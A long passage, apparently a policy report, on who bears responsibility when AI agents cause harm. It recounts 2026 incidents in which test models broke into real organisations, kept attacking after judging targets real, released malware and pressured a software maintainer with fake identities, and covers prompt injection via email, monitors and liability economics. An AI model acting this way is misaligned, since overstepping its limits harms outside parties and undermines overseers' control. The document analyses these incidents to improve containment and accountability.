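However, the records may be inaccurate, and the bank can check only some of the claims in them from outside. For instance, it can compare the number of actions in the vendor's log with the number of requests on the developer's bill. If the developer charged for 10,400 requests and the log accounts for 10,350, someone should explain the other 50. But the bank has no such check on the developer's stated failure rate, or on whether the developer's staff saw an alert and ignored it. The bank also can't run the replays itself, because they require a version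 of the model that the developer may have retired and another that the developer would have to train. Without outside access, the developer would run the calculation even though it may owe the money.

Settling these questions requires a right to inspect the developer's systems. Few banks could use that right themselves, but a shared inspector, bound to secrecy, could do so and publish only the failure rate and whether the records were accurate. The inspector could use invented emails, so no customer's correspondence would have to leave the bank. Nobody had tested the model with payment tools attached, so the developer's files would hold no results for that setup, and the inspector would also need to run its own tests.

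## What the 2026 security tests showed about divided control

An inspector that runs its own tests also has to keep the model from doing harm during them. In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations during security tests. The Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta models were being tested in environments run by Irregular, a security-testing company. Each developer controlled its model and Irregular controlled the test environment, so these cases show how expert firms handled a dangerous task when they divided control of it.

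### How simulated attacks reached real organisations

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. Developers use them before release to find out how much damage a model could do. They switch off the public version's safeguards, because these would hide the model's full ability. The barrier around the test environment is then the main protection for outsiders.

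Irregular built the environments and invented the companies inside them. Anthropic supplied the models and a prompt telling them they were in a simulation without internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the environments did have internet access, and neither firm knew. Anthropic accepts that both firms could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly, and that checking every connection beforehand and monitoring the tests live would have helped.

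Anthropic began its review on 23 July, only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by 24 July. The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Across six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. On 27 July Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to notify the three organisations. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything, although the earliest incident dated from April.

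Four of the six runs affected the same real company, which shared its name with a fictional target chosen by Irregular. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, the model worked out that the company was real and continued. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. A model that Anthropic had built for internal research broke into a third organisation but stopped when it concluded that its target was real. It may have stopped by luck, because it usually continued when Anthropic later replayed the run from earlier points.

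The July search had missed a batch of transcripts. Anthropic noticed this in August while collecting material for METR, the nonprofit it had asked to investigate, and found a fourth incident in the batch. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January after trying and failing to abandon its task. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to examine, and the review turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

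Each of the seven runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person who checked every few hours would have had several chances to stop the run.

### What Irregular's other customers disclosed

Irregular told OpenAI about a similar problem on 29 July, two days after Anthropic had contacted Irregular. OpenAI (2026) says that its models were also supposed to be cut off from the internet, but that one attacked a real website whose name matched the fictional target's. Irregular had found no effects beyond that site's data, though its audit was still under way. OpenAI does not describe finding the problem itself, and it seems to have learned of it because a competitor had checked its own records and the two companies used the same evaluator.

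Less is known about Meta's case. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, Meta confirmed that an error by its evaluator gave the Muse Spark 1.1 model internet access and that the model exploited a weakness at a company Meta did not name. The Information, a technology news site, had also reported that the model altered that company's internal systems, which Meta has not confirmed. An Irregular spokesperson attributed the case to the same fault that Anthropic had disclosed.

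The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* lists Google among developers that have disclosed unwanted behaviour by their agents. It also lists the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, whose case had nothing to do with Irregular, so being on the list is not evidence that Google's case involved Irregular.

A shared evaluator can spread one mistake to several developers, but it can also warn all of them once somebody finds the mistake. Customers should not have to rely on the evaluator's goodwill for that warning. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that anyone who buys a test should be able to find out months later whether it ran on a setup that turned out to be faulty. The evaluator would need to record the configuration used for every run. This would take little effort, and without the records even an honest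 evaluator might be unable to answer.

### Where Anthropic and Irregular disagree

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published on 14 August, traces the problem to "a single evaluation scenario" and describes the later disclosures as the same underlying issue. But Anthropic had written two weeks earlier that each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Irregular may have meant only the test with the unlucky company name, which takes up most of its post. If so, it has publicly explained very little about how Mythos 5 and the research model got out.

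The two firms also leave it unclear why the environments had internet access. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" with its partner in one place and a "misconfiguration" in another. A misunderstanding would mean the firms had different ideas of what the test allowed, while a misconfiguration could happen even if they agreed, because somebody set the test up wrongly. Irregular calls the access unintentional, but says controlled internet access is sometimes critical to a realistic test. It plans a clearer process for agreeing each test's setup and assumptions with customers.

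This would matter a great deal if the firms argued over who should pay. If Anthropic had asked for a sealed environment and Irregular left it open, Irregular would be mainly at fault. If nobody had written down whether the test should have internet access, each firm could have assumed the other was handling it, much like the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed. OpenAI's statement that its test should have been isolated suggests a setup error, at least in its case.

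Irregular also mentions time pressure. Before a release, it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on several models. It does not say who sets that deadline, but the deadline presumably depends largely on the developer's launch date. A developer that wants quick results may therefore be shortening the evaluator's safety checks without intending to. When Irregular designed the test, it checked its fictional company name against real ones but missed a little-known website. It now wants to repeat such checks before each run, since somebody can register a new website at any time.

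Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This attitude is useful for a firm that has to improve its own procedures, because it rules out waiting for the other firm to act. But the promise covers only repairs, and does not commit Anthropic to compensating the organisations its models broke into or settle what Irregular owes Anthropic.

The accounts changed most in their assessment of the models. Irregular argued that the attacked website had weak security and that most leading models could have broken into it, so the incident revealed little about any one of them. In July Anthropic likewise considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developer intends. In September it partly withdrew that judgement because it had put too much trust in the models' statements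 that they believed they were in a simulation. After replaying the runs with altered evidence and examining the models' internal workings, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

That conclusion makes Anthropic more responsible, since Irregular could close a connection but not retrain Claude. It also makes Anthropic's account more credible, because a company has little to gain from inventing a fault in its own product. The first explanation, that the environment was at fault, came from a review that had lasted about a week.

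### What the numbers can support

Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500. Irregular also reported a low rate, with such incidents occurring in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. But Anthropic's total covers every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, across many kinds of test. If only a few thousand of those runs used the faulty scenarios, the rate among them would be much higher.

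Irregular has not published a total for all its customers. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) relays criticism from Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who said the company's report was heavy on "marketing spin" and made several break-ins sound like one. The criticism is fair about the missing total, because Irregular could publish a combined number without naming any customers, though it may owe them confidentiality about individual cases.

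All these cases also come from firms that decided for themselves where to look and what to publish. Anthropic searched hardest and has disclosed the most, but that does not mean it has the worst record, since a developer that searched less or kept fewer records would have less to report. Even Anthropic, which had every reason to be thorough, missed an incident the first time it looked. METR (2026), which also runs evaluations, announced in August that its own initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

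These few cases show that two capable firms can miss an open connection between them. They cannot show how often tests go wrong, or whether outside evaluators are more dangerous than a developer's own staff. OpenAI itself ran the test environment from which its agents reached Hugging Face.

The numbers do help explain why nobody noticed. Anthropic has acknowledged that it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts from its evaluations after the fact. Suppose it had picked a tenth of the 141,006 at random. The chance that the sample included at least one of the six runs is:

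1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

So even a perfect reviewer with 14,000 transcripts to read would have had about a 50% chance of missing every incident. A faulty connection is much easier to find, because it exists whether or not a model uses it. Trying to reach an outside address once before the test could have exposed it.

### Power, information, duty and consequence

The table applies the four-part test to the Irregular incidents. It includes the organisations that the models broke into, because they bore some of the consequences.

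| Firm | Power to act | Information | Stated duty | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Close the connection, rename the target, stop a run | Ran the environment and could inspect its settings and logs | Contract not public | Paused tests, public criticism |
| Anthropic | Withhold the model, demand a check, rewrite the prompt, retrain | Held the transcripts but had not read the relevant ones | Contract not public | Paused tests, a long search, public criticism |
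| OpenAI | Withhold the model, demand a check, retrain | Learned of the fault from Irregular | Contract not public | Public criticism |
| Meta | Withhold the model, demand a check, retrain | Not public | Contract not public | Public criticism |
| Organisations attacked | Secure their own systems | The two that Anthropic reached knew nothing until it told them | No known contract with either firm | Intrusion, lost credentials or data, cost of repairs |

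Irregular was the natural firm to keep the environment sealed because it had the power to do so and could have obtained the information it needed with almost no effort. As ComplexDiscovery points out, whether it had a clear duty depends on unpublished contracts. The consequences it has faced are mostly reputational. Irregular's post and the first disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI mention no refund, penalty or compensation. A security firm depends on its reputation, so the harm is real, but it occurred only because Anthropic searched its files and published what it found.

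Anthropic passes the test for two other tasks. It alone could make Claude more willing to stop, and it could refuse to provide a model without the usual safeguards until someone had proved that the environment was closed. It also had the information in the transcripts, but it had not read them, so they gave it no warning.

OpenAI and Meta had the same power over their own models. It is harder to judge what they knew, partly because Meta has not released a full report. Developers like them cannot safely treat an evaluator's environment as someone else's responsibility, even when they pay an expert to provide it. OpenAI seems to accept this, as it announced a review of how it agrees the scope of outside tests, decides on requests for internet access, and sets expectations for monitoring, stopping and reporting.

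The organisations attacked were in the weakest position. They could have secured their systems better, and Irregular notes that the website in the name mix-up lacked several common protections, but nobody had asked them if they wanted to take part in a test.

### The duties Anthropic asked evaluators to accept

After the incidents, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models. When it resumed them, it asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to practices in four areas. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes these practices and states that Anthropic also follows them internally.

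The test should run in a sealed environment that has no internet access by default and connects only to the model. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator first work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run in which the model leaves its permitted area.

Someone should verify the isolation before every evaluation. The evaluator should also have the model look for weaknesses in the environment, under close human supervision, and should confirm that the exercise has a solution. An unsolvable exercise is a hazard because a model that cannot reach its target tends to look elsewhere, as Opus 4.7 and the research model both did after failing to reach their simulated targets.

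Every prompt should state which targets and actions the exercise allows. Evaluators should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as factual claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the connection turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, but the factual claim is false and may persuade the model that everything it sees is part of the exercise.

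Monitoring software should be given the scope of the exercise and should track the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic in real time. If the model leaves that scope, the software should alert a person and end the run.

These practices fit the failures well, some better than others. Checking the isolation would probably have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents. Defining the scope more clearly would have helped with some models more than others. When Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

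How well monitoring works depends on what the software checks. In Anthropic's trials, its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a different set, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. Evaluators should therefore give more weight to where the network traffic goes than to the model's explanation of it.

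Surprisingly, none of the practices gives a model a way to end an exercise that seems to have gone wrong, even though the early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task and could not. A stop command that also alerted a person would be simple to add.

Anthropic wants the isolation verified before every evaluation but doesn't specify who should verify it. If the evaluator checks its own work, it may not catch a misunderstanding about the setup. A responsibility matrix would have the evaluator seal the environment and the developer try to reach an outside address from within it. The evaluation couldn't start until both had recorded the result.

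Anthropic has also announced no penalty for a breach. In August it wrote that it had asked partners to commit to the practices, many of which are worded only as things an evaluator "should" do. By September it was calling them requirements that partners must meet before they run these models. The obvious penalty is to withhold the next model, which would be severe for a company that sells evaluations. But this would work only if Anthropic learned of the breach, and an evaluator that expects to lose a client may be slower to report a mistake. It would be better to punish concealment heavily and treat prompt reports leniently.

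A developer could also misuse its power to withhold models. Evaluators have to tell the developer, and sometimes the public, when a model is dangerous. If the developer alone decides whether an evaluator has broken the rules, it can use a minor lapse to drop an unwelcome critic. An outside auditor could make that decision instead. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that in October three US agencies, led by the standards institute NIST, recommended ten practices for handling incidents in AI training and evaluation, including the use of outside auditors. The practices give an auditor a standard to apply, but they are voluntary, so they don't require anyone to hire one.

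The agencies also define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions without instruction and in breach of the operator's limits. The definition can include an agent that takes advantage of human error, so an evaluator could not exclude a case like Irregular's by pointing to the faulty setup. But it would leave out the payments case, because the agencies treat an order hidden in an email as an instruction.

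### When the internet access was deliberate

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month, but it did not result from a misunderstanding with a contractor. AISI ran the test in its own research environment, deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and turned off the developers' cyber filters, as its agreements with them allowed.

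According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 runs at a cyber exercise, and in 10 of those runs agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the maintainer refused after a warning from Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that several cases came close.

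AISI and Anthropic measured different things. AISI counted any action outside the limits of one difficult exercise, which occurred in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. That is thousands of times the rate in Anthropic's search, which counted successful break-ins across a huge collection of tests.

Having one organisation in charge did not prevent the incident. AISI had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone because it had not thought this necessary. In some runs, an error in the prompt also made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules.

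Undivided control may have made the response faster. The behaviour started on 25 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour. Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for months. AISI's team was watching its own network and had the authority to shut the test down without consulting anyone. But its agents also behaved more conspicuously than those in Anthropic's incidents, and the alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had nothing designed to watch the test itself. Less conspicuous agents might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

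The developers still had some control, because AISI needed their agreement to test without filters. But they learned of the trouble later than AISI's staff did. OpenAI says AISI told it on 3 August, six days after the alert. That delay may be reasonable for an investigation involving several models, but if the fault had been in OpenAI's model, other testers could have encountered it in that time. A test agreement could require a brief warning within a day, with a full account later.

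AISI has since tightened its network controls and begun adding live monitoring. Staff must now justify internet access for each test, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open access is no longer standard at AISI. Requiring a justification is better than banning internet access outright, because real attackers use the internet. A test without it may understate what a model can do, and a developer could then release the model with too few safeguards.

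AISI also investigated why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did by giving the model a summary of its work so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no part in the test. According to The Indian Express, this did not make the model attack less often. It sometimes agreed that the attack would be harmful and then went ahead. Relying on a well-written prompt is therefore risky. AISI (2026) sensibly concludes that the environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

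### METR's review and Irregular's white paper

By September METR had signed an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents independently. Anthropic promised to give METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to let its employees share confidential information. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. AISI also planned a METR review of its own incident.

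METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents by late November. Its 5 November report on Anthropic covered how much AI is speeding up the company's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

METR is reasonably well placed to do the job. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. KSL adds that Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could give in the November report. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that a METR team working inside Anthropic may publish assessments, including of incidents,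 without prior approval. Anthropic may still redact some material, such as customer data and certain details of how its models are built. These exceptions should not prevent METR from reporting who checked the internet connection.

METR might not concentrate on that question, however. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists what METR thinks such an investigation should establish. Most of the list is about the model: how its reasoning developed, whether it deceived anyone, whether it would have gone further, and what in its training produced the behaviour. The list also includes safeguards, but a review could answer all of these questions and barely examine how Anthropic and Irregular divided the work.

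Irregular promised a white paper on how to run such tests safely, including when to allow internet access, and OpenAI said it would take part. The white paper does not seem to have appeared by late November either. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported in August that Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it had a new process for containing them.

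The white paper could set a useful common standard, but Irregular and its customers would be writing the rules for their own work. It also might not explain what the firms had agreed before the tests went wrong. To establish that, an investigator would need the contracts, the setup documents and Irregular's network logs. The access Anthropic has described for METR covers Anthropic's own transcripts and staff.

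## Whether contracts give the firm with control a reason to use it

One attempt to reach an outside address would have exposed the open connection in the Irregular tests, yet the first disclosures about the tests mention no refund or penalty. Economists and legal scholars have long studied how to give a firm a reason to take such an easy precaution, and their basic answer is to make the firm pay for the harm if it does nothing. But AI contracts often cap what the developer owes.

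### The least-cost avoider

The least-cost avoider is the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. Calabresi and Melamed (1972) argued in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* that if efficiency were the only goal, this party should bear the cost of accidents. The party would then pay for a precaution when it costs less than the losses it prevents, and otherwise accept the losses. They also thought that a society should consider how its rules distribute wealth.

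If a court does not know who the least-cost avoider is, Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost on the party that can most easily pay someone else to prevent the harm. In the payments case, that is probably the vendor, because it has contracts with both the bank and the developer.

*Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva* is the Spanish translation of an article on strict liability by Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972). They look for the party best placed both to weigh accidents against precautions and to act on the result. They accept that one party may be better at weighing and another at acting. With AI, for example, a developer may have the test results while a vendor controls the permissions.

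They also show how a rule can lead to the more expensive precaution. Suppose an injurer could prevent a $100 accident for $5 and the victim could prevent it for $50. If a careless victim gets no compensation, the injurer may skip the $5 precaution and rely on the victim to spend $50. Contracts that leave human review to the customer can have the same effect.

### A payment that costs $10 million

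Suppose the bank also offers the payments agent to much larger companies. Across these companies, there is a 2% chance each year of a wrongful payment that costs the bank $10 million, so the average loss is $200,000 a year. Each firm in the chain can take one precaution.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Cut in the yearly chance | Average loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer trains the model to resist hidden instructions | $30,000 | 1.2 points | $120,000 |
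| Vendor limits what the agent can change | $20,000 | 0.5 points | $50,000 |
| Bank staff review payments | $90,000 | 0.5 points | $50,000 |

The bank's own precaution isn't worth the money. Reviews would reduce the average loss to $150,000 but cost $90,000, for a total of $240,000. If the bank bears every loss and cannot buy the upstream fixes, its cheapest choice is to do nothing and expect to lose $200,000 a year. With the developer's and the vendor's precautions in place, the yearly chance falls to 0.3% and the total cost is:

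$30,000 + $20,000 + (0.3% × $10,000,000) = $80,000

Making the bank answer for everything therefore wastes $120,000 a year, even if the bank behaves sensibly.

The developer is the least-cost avoider because it pays $25,000 for each percentage point of risk it removes, compared with $40,000 for the vendor and $180,000 for the bank. But the cheapest outcome also requires the vendor's limits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party with no exposure under the rule is likely to invest too little.

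The developer recovers the cost of its fix only if it bears at least 25% of the loss, and the vendor recovers the cost of its limits only if it bears at least 40%. A contract that put 35% on the developer, 45% on the vendor and 20% on the bank would give both suppliers a reason to act.

### Bargaining to the same result

Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would reach the efficient result whoever was liable. In his example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbour's farm, and a third steer would destroy another $3 of crops a year. If the rancher is liable, keeping the steer costs him $3 in compensation. If he isn't, keeping it means turning down up to $3 that the farmer would pay him to get rid of it. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him after his other costs.

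The bank could bargain in the same way. The developer's fix is worth $120,000 a year to the bank, and the developer should accept anything above $30,000. The vendor's limits are worth $50,000 and cost $20,000. If the bank bought both, the total cost would be $80,000, the same as if the developer had been liable and paid the vendor to add the limits. Liability would affect only how the firms split that cost.

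Medema (2020) states that an efficient result requires people to be rational and bargaining to cost nothing. Calabresi and Melamed note that costless bargaining has to include perfect knowledge. Coase himself called the assumption of costless bargaining "very unrealistic". Real parties have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it.

The bank cannot see the developer's precautions, which makes inspection a serious problem. Suppose the bank pays $60,000 a year for the fix and the developer keeps the money without retraining the model. The bank would still have a 98% chance of getting through the year without a loss, compared with 99.2% if the developer had done the work. It could therefore go decades without learning whether the developer had retrained the model.

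Standard terms prevent many negotiations from starting. Even where a developer would negotiate, one fix would protect all its customers, so each bank has a reason to wait for another to pay for it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the same problem when deployers check AI agents, because each deployer pays the full cost of its own checks but gets only a small part of the benefit.

People outside the contract, such as the supplier still waiting for its £60,000, have no part in the bargain. Coase recognised that bargaining becomes much harder when factory smoke affects a vast number of people, and he considered direct regulation a possible answer.

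A firm may also be unable to pay what it has promised. If the vendor has only $300,000, it cannot lose more than that, so limiting the agent would save it an average of 0.5% × $300,000 = $1,500 a year, far below the $20,000 cost. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests that firms offering high-risk agents might have to buy insurance or post a bond (money set aside for claims) before they can be certified. That would help pay victims, but it would give the vendor a reason to take more care only if doing so lowered its premium or protected its own money.

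### What a $40,000 cap does to the developer's choice

Now suppose the developer is liable, but its contract caps what it owes at one year's fees, $40,000. The fix reduces the chance of having to pay by 1.2 percentage points, so it saves the developer:

1.2% × $40,000 = $480 a year for each customer

A developer would not spend $30,000 on a fix to save $480 on one customer, but the same fix can protect every customer. It would pay for itself with 63 customers in the same position, each with its own contract and cap. With 100, the developer would save $48,000 a year. Calabresi and Hirschoff made a similar point about a $100 safety device that prevents ten equal accidents and so costs $10 per accident avoided.

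The incentive is still far too weak. For 100 banks, the fix would prevent an average of $12 million in losses a year, but if it cost $50,000 instead of $30,000, the developer would skip it to save $2,000.

The number of contracts also affects whether the developer would buy the fix. If all 100 banks bought the agent from one vendor, the developer would owe at most $40,000 a year in total. Assuming thefts at different banks are independent, the fix would reduce the chance of at least one theft in the year from about 87% to 55%. That would reduce the developer's expected payments by about $12,600, so the developer would not buy the fix.

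A firm that is liable no matter how careful it was, but pays less than the full harm, has too little reason to take care, according to a survey of the economics of liability by Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998). In this example, the cap would have to be at least $2.5 million for the fix to be worth its cost for a single customer.

They also show that the payment can be smaller if a firm owes money only when it falls below a standard of care. Suppose the contract limits how often the model may obey hidden instructions, and the fix would keep the model within that limit. A developer that bought the fix would owe nothing, so it would eliminate its 2% chance of paying. A cap of $1.5 million would then be enough. A small bank would still have trouble getting the developer to agree to these terms, but it would be asking for less, and a developer confident in its model would have less to fear from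 them.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) notes that a liable model provider may pass the cost to downstream firms through higher access fees. The banks would then pay for some of their own protection. But the provider would usually still have a reason to make the fix, because doing so would reduce the claims it had to pay.

### What the calculation leaves out

Reputation could matter more than the cap. If one theft would cost the developer $2.5 million in lost business, the fix would pay for itself even with a single customer. But buyers can punish the developer only if they learn which model was involved, and public records of AI incidents often don't name the firms. A large developer may also have customers who cannot easily leave.

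The precautions may also overlap. The $80,000 total assumes that the two cuts in risk add up, but the vendor's limits might instead remove a quarter of whatever risk remains. After the developer's fix had reduced the chance to 0.8%, the limits would reduce it only to 0.6%. They would save $20,000 and cost $20,000, so they would only break even. Other precautions work better together, such as the bank's reviews and a screen that shows the old account number beside the new one.

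The calculation also assumes that the chances of a loss are known, but nobody has good figures for how often a new model will cause a $10 million loss, and thieves will look for ways around any fix. The calculation leaves out legal costs, which make small claims not worth bringing, and the possibility that a model trained to catch more fraud will also reject genuine invoices.

### What customers manage to negotiate

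There is little systematic evidence on how AI firms bargain over liability. Most published accounts come from law firms describing the contracts they see. One, a US article on Mondaq, suggests negotiating a higher liability cap for particular AI claims, or separate caps for different kinds of loss. Either would be easier for a vendor to accept than a higher cap on all claims.

The best-documented negotiations involved very powerful customers. The US government got suppliers to agree to vet subcontractors and report breaches, and a group of large banks persuaded Anthropic to let customers hold their own data. The published accounts describe customers gaining information and control, but no large increase in what a developer pays after a loss. This may be because developers refuse to accept more liability, or because large customers value information more.

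*Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that this would change if sellers of agents had to bear the real cost of failures. They would then compete on how much liability they could absorb rather than on how much work their agents could automate. That would be good for customers, but it would favour firms with a lot of capital, and the vendor with $300,000 would need an insurer.

### Which AI losses insurers cover

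An insurer could solve some of the bargaining problems. If one insurer covered all 100 banks for the full $10 million, the lack of the $30,000 fix would cost it an average of $12 million a year. It would not have to wait for a bank to pay for the fix, and it could employ specialists to inspect the model. It could then offer lower premiums to banks that used a tested model, which would give developers a commercial reason to pass the test.

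Most insurers have not yet priced AI risk. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, the broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurance covers is "silent", meaning that ordinary policies neither explicitly include nor exclude it. If an insurer has not considered the risk, a careful firm may pay the same premium as a careless one.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines which risks insurers publicly accept by comparing 55 AI threats with 26 insurance items: 14 AI-specific products, six ordinary types of policy and six exclusions. Three people independently coded each combination from public materials. The researchers counted a threat as covered if an insurer's product page named it, even if they hadn't seen the policy, so they treat their count of covered threats as an upper limit.

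It is unclear whether insurance would cover the loss in the payments agent case. Leung and colleagues note that a claim on a cyber policy may depend on whether instructions planted in a prompt count as "unauthorized access to a Computer System". The thief never logged in, and the agent had permission to edit the account number. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) raises a similar doubt about PocketOS Software, whose coding agent deleted the company's production databases in April 2026. The agent used valid credentials and there was no intruder, so a cyber policy may not apply.

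Some insurers are removing the uncertainty by excluding AI. In January 2026 the body that drafts standard US policy forms published optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The immediate effect is smaller than that number suggests, because an insurer can file an exclusion without using it, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. The main form applies to injury, property damage and advertising claims, so it would probably not affect a claim for a stolen payment.

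A broad AI exclusion in an AI vendor's professional liability policy could remove cover for almost everything the vendor sells. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* quotes an exclusion from the insurer Berkley that applies to claims from any use of AI "by any person or entity". In April 2026, the law firm Jones Day still considered many AI losses covered by traditional policies, but warned customers to check again at each renewal.

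Other insurers now sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, which would be enough for the $10 million payment. Cowbell plans to offer a policy from 1 January 2027 to small and medium-sized US businesses that use agents. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* lists misdirected transactions among the losses that policy may cover. Buyers should check the limit for AI claims, which can be much lower than the policy's total. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a company with $5 million of cyber insurance that would receive only $500,000 for an AI claim.

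Demand for AI insurance is strong, at least in surveys. The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, found that more than 90% of the businesses it asked believed they needed AI cover, and that over two thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. Firms that had already suffered serious AI incidents tended to be more interested. If mostly risky firms buy a policy, its price has to rise, which drives away safer ones.

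Many warnings about insurance gaps come from brokers and start-ups that would profit from selling more insurance. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry consider the warnings overblown for this reason. But the exclusions are on public record, and brokers don't benefit when an insurer refuses to cover a client.

### The controls insurers ask for

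Insurers can require precautions that a bank could not get on its own. Hindustan Times reports that insurers often price AI policies by simulating how often the system makes mistakes, which amounts to an audit of the technology. Brokers and insurers also told the newspaper that guardrails could become a condition of cover. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* reports that insurers are already changing the questions they ask applicants, and that some cover comes with special conditions.

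Leung and colleagues think controls should come before insurance for some agents, especially those that can access private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. This combination leaves them open to hidden instructions. The payments agent does all three. An insurer could refuse to cover it until the vendor removed its ability to edit account numbers.

An insurance policy can also give the vendor a reason to watch for model updates. Bloomberg Law notes that some policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model, used for its declared purpose. If the developer replaced the model without telling anyone, the vendor might discover after a theft that its insurance covered only the old one. The vendor would therefore have a strong reason to demand notice, but the policy would give the developer no new reason to provide it.

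Insurance can weaken incentives too, because a vendor that has passed its losses to an insurer may take less care. Insurers usually leave part of the loss with the policyholder for this reason. Policy conditions may also discourage honesty. David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, suggested that an insurer could use a safety problem reported inside a company to refuse cover for its directors. Directors might respond by fixing problems sooner, or by making sure fewer reports reach them.

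The largest obstacle is that one model can fail for many customers at once. Insurers rely on only a few customers having large losses in the same year. If one faulty update caused a $10 million theft at each of the 100 banks, the total would be $1 billion, twenty times Munich Re's limit. An Aon executive, cited by Infosecurity Magazine, said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 related claims caused by one AI provider.

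GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that AI insurance policies with coverage limits in the billions are possible by 2030 if the industry cooperates on incident data, standards and monitoring. Its options for catastrophes include government support and a fund that developers own jointly. Such a fund would give each developer a financial reason to care about the others' precautions. But insurers have little data on losses involving AI agents, so nobody can yet show that the conditions they set reduce the number of thefts.

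### Incentives other than damages

A contract can make the developer lose something before a theft happens. The table compares three ways to do this with capped damages, assuming the vendor pays the developer $40,000 a year and a test can show whether the model has the fix.

| Measure | What the developer loses without the fix | When it takes effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages capped at $40,000 | $480 a year on average | After a theft, and perhaps a lawsuit | Far too small for a single contract |
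| $10,000 of the fee depends on passing an audit | $10,000 a year | Before any theft | The developer may train the model for the test |
| Retesting after each update, with a right to leave | Up to $40,000 a year in fees | Within days of an update | Changing models is expensive |
| Suspending the agent | About $770 a week, if fees depend on use | The same day | The bank loses the service too |

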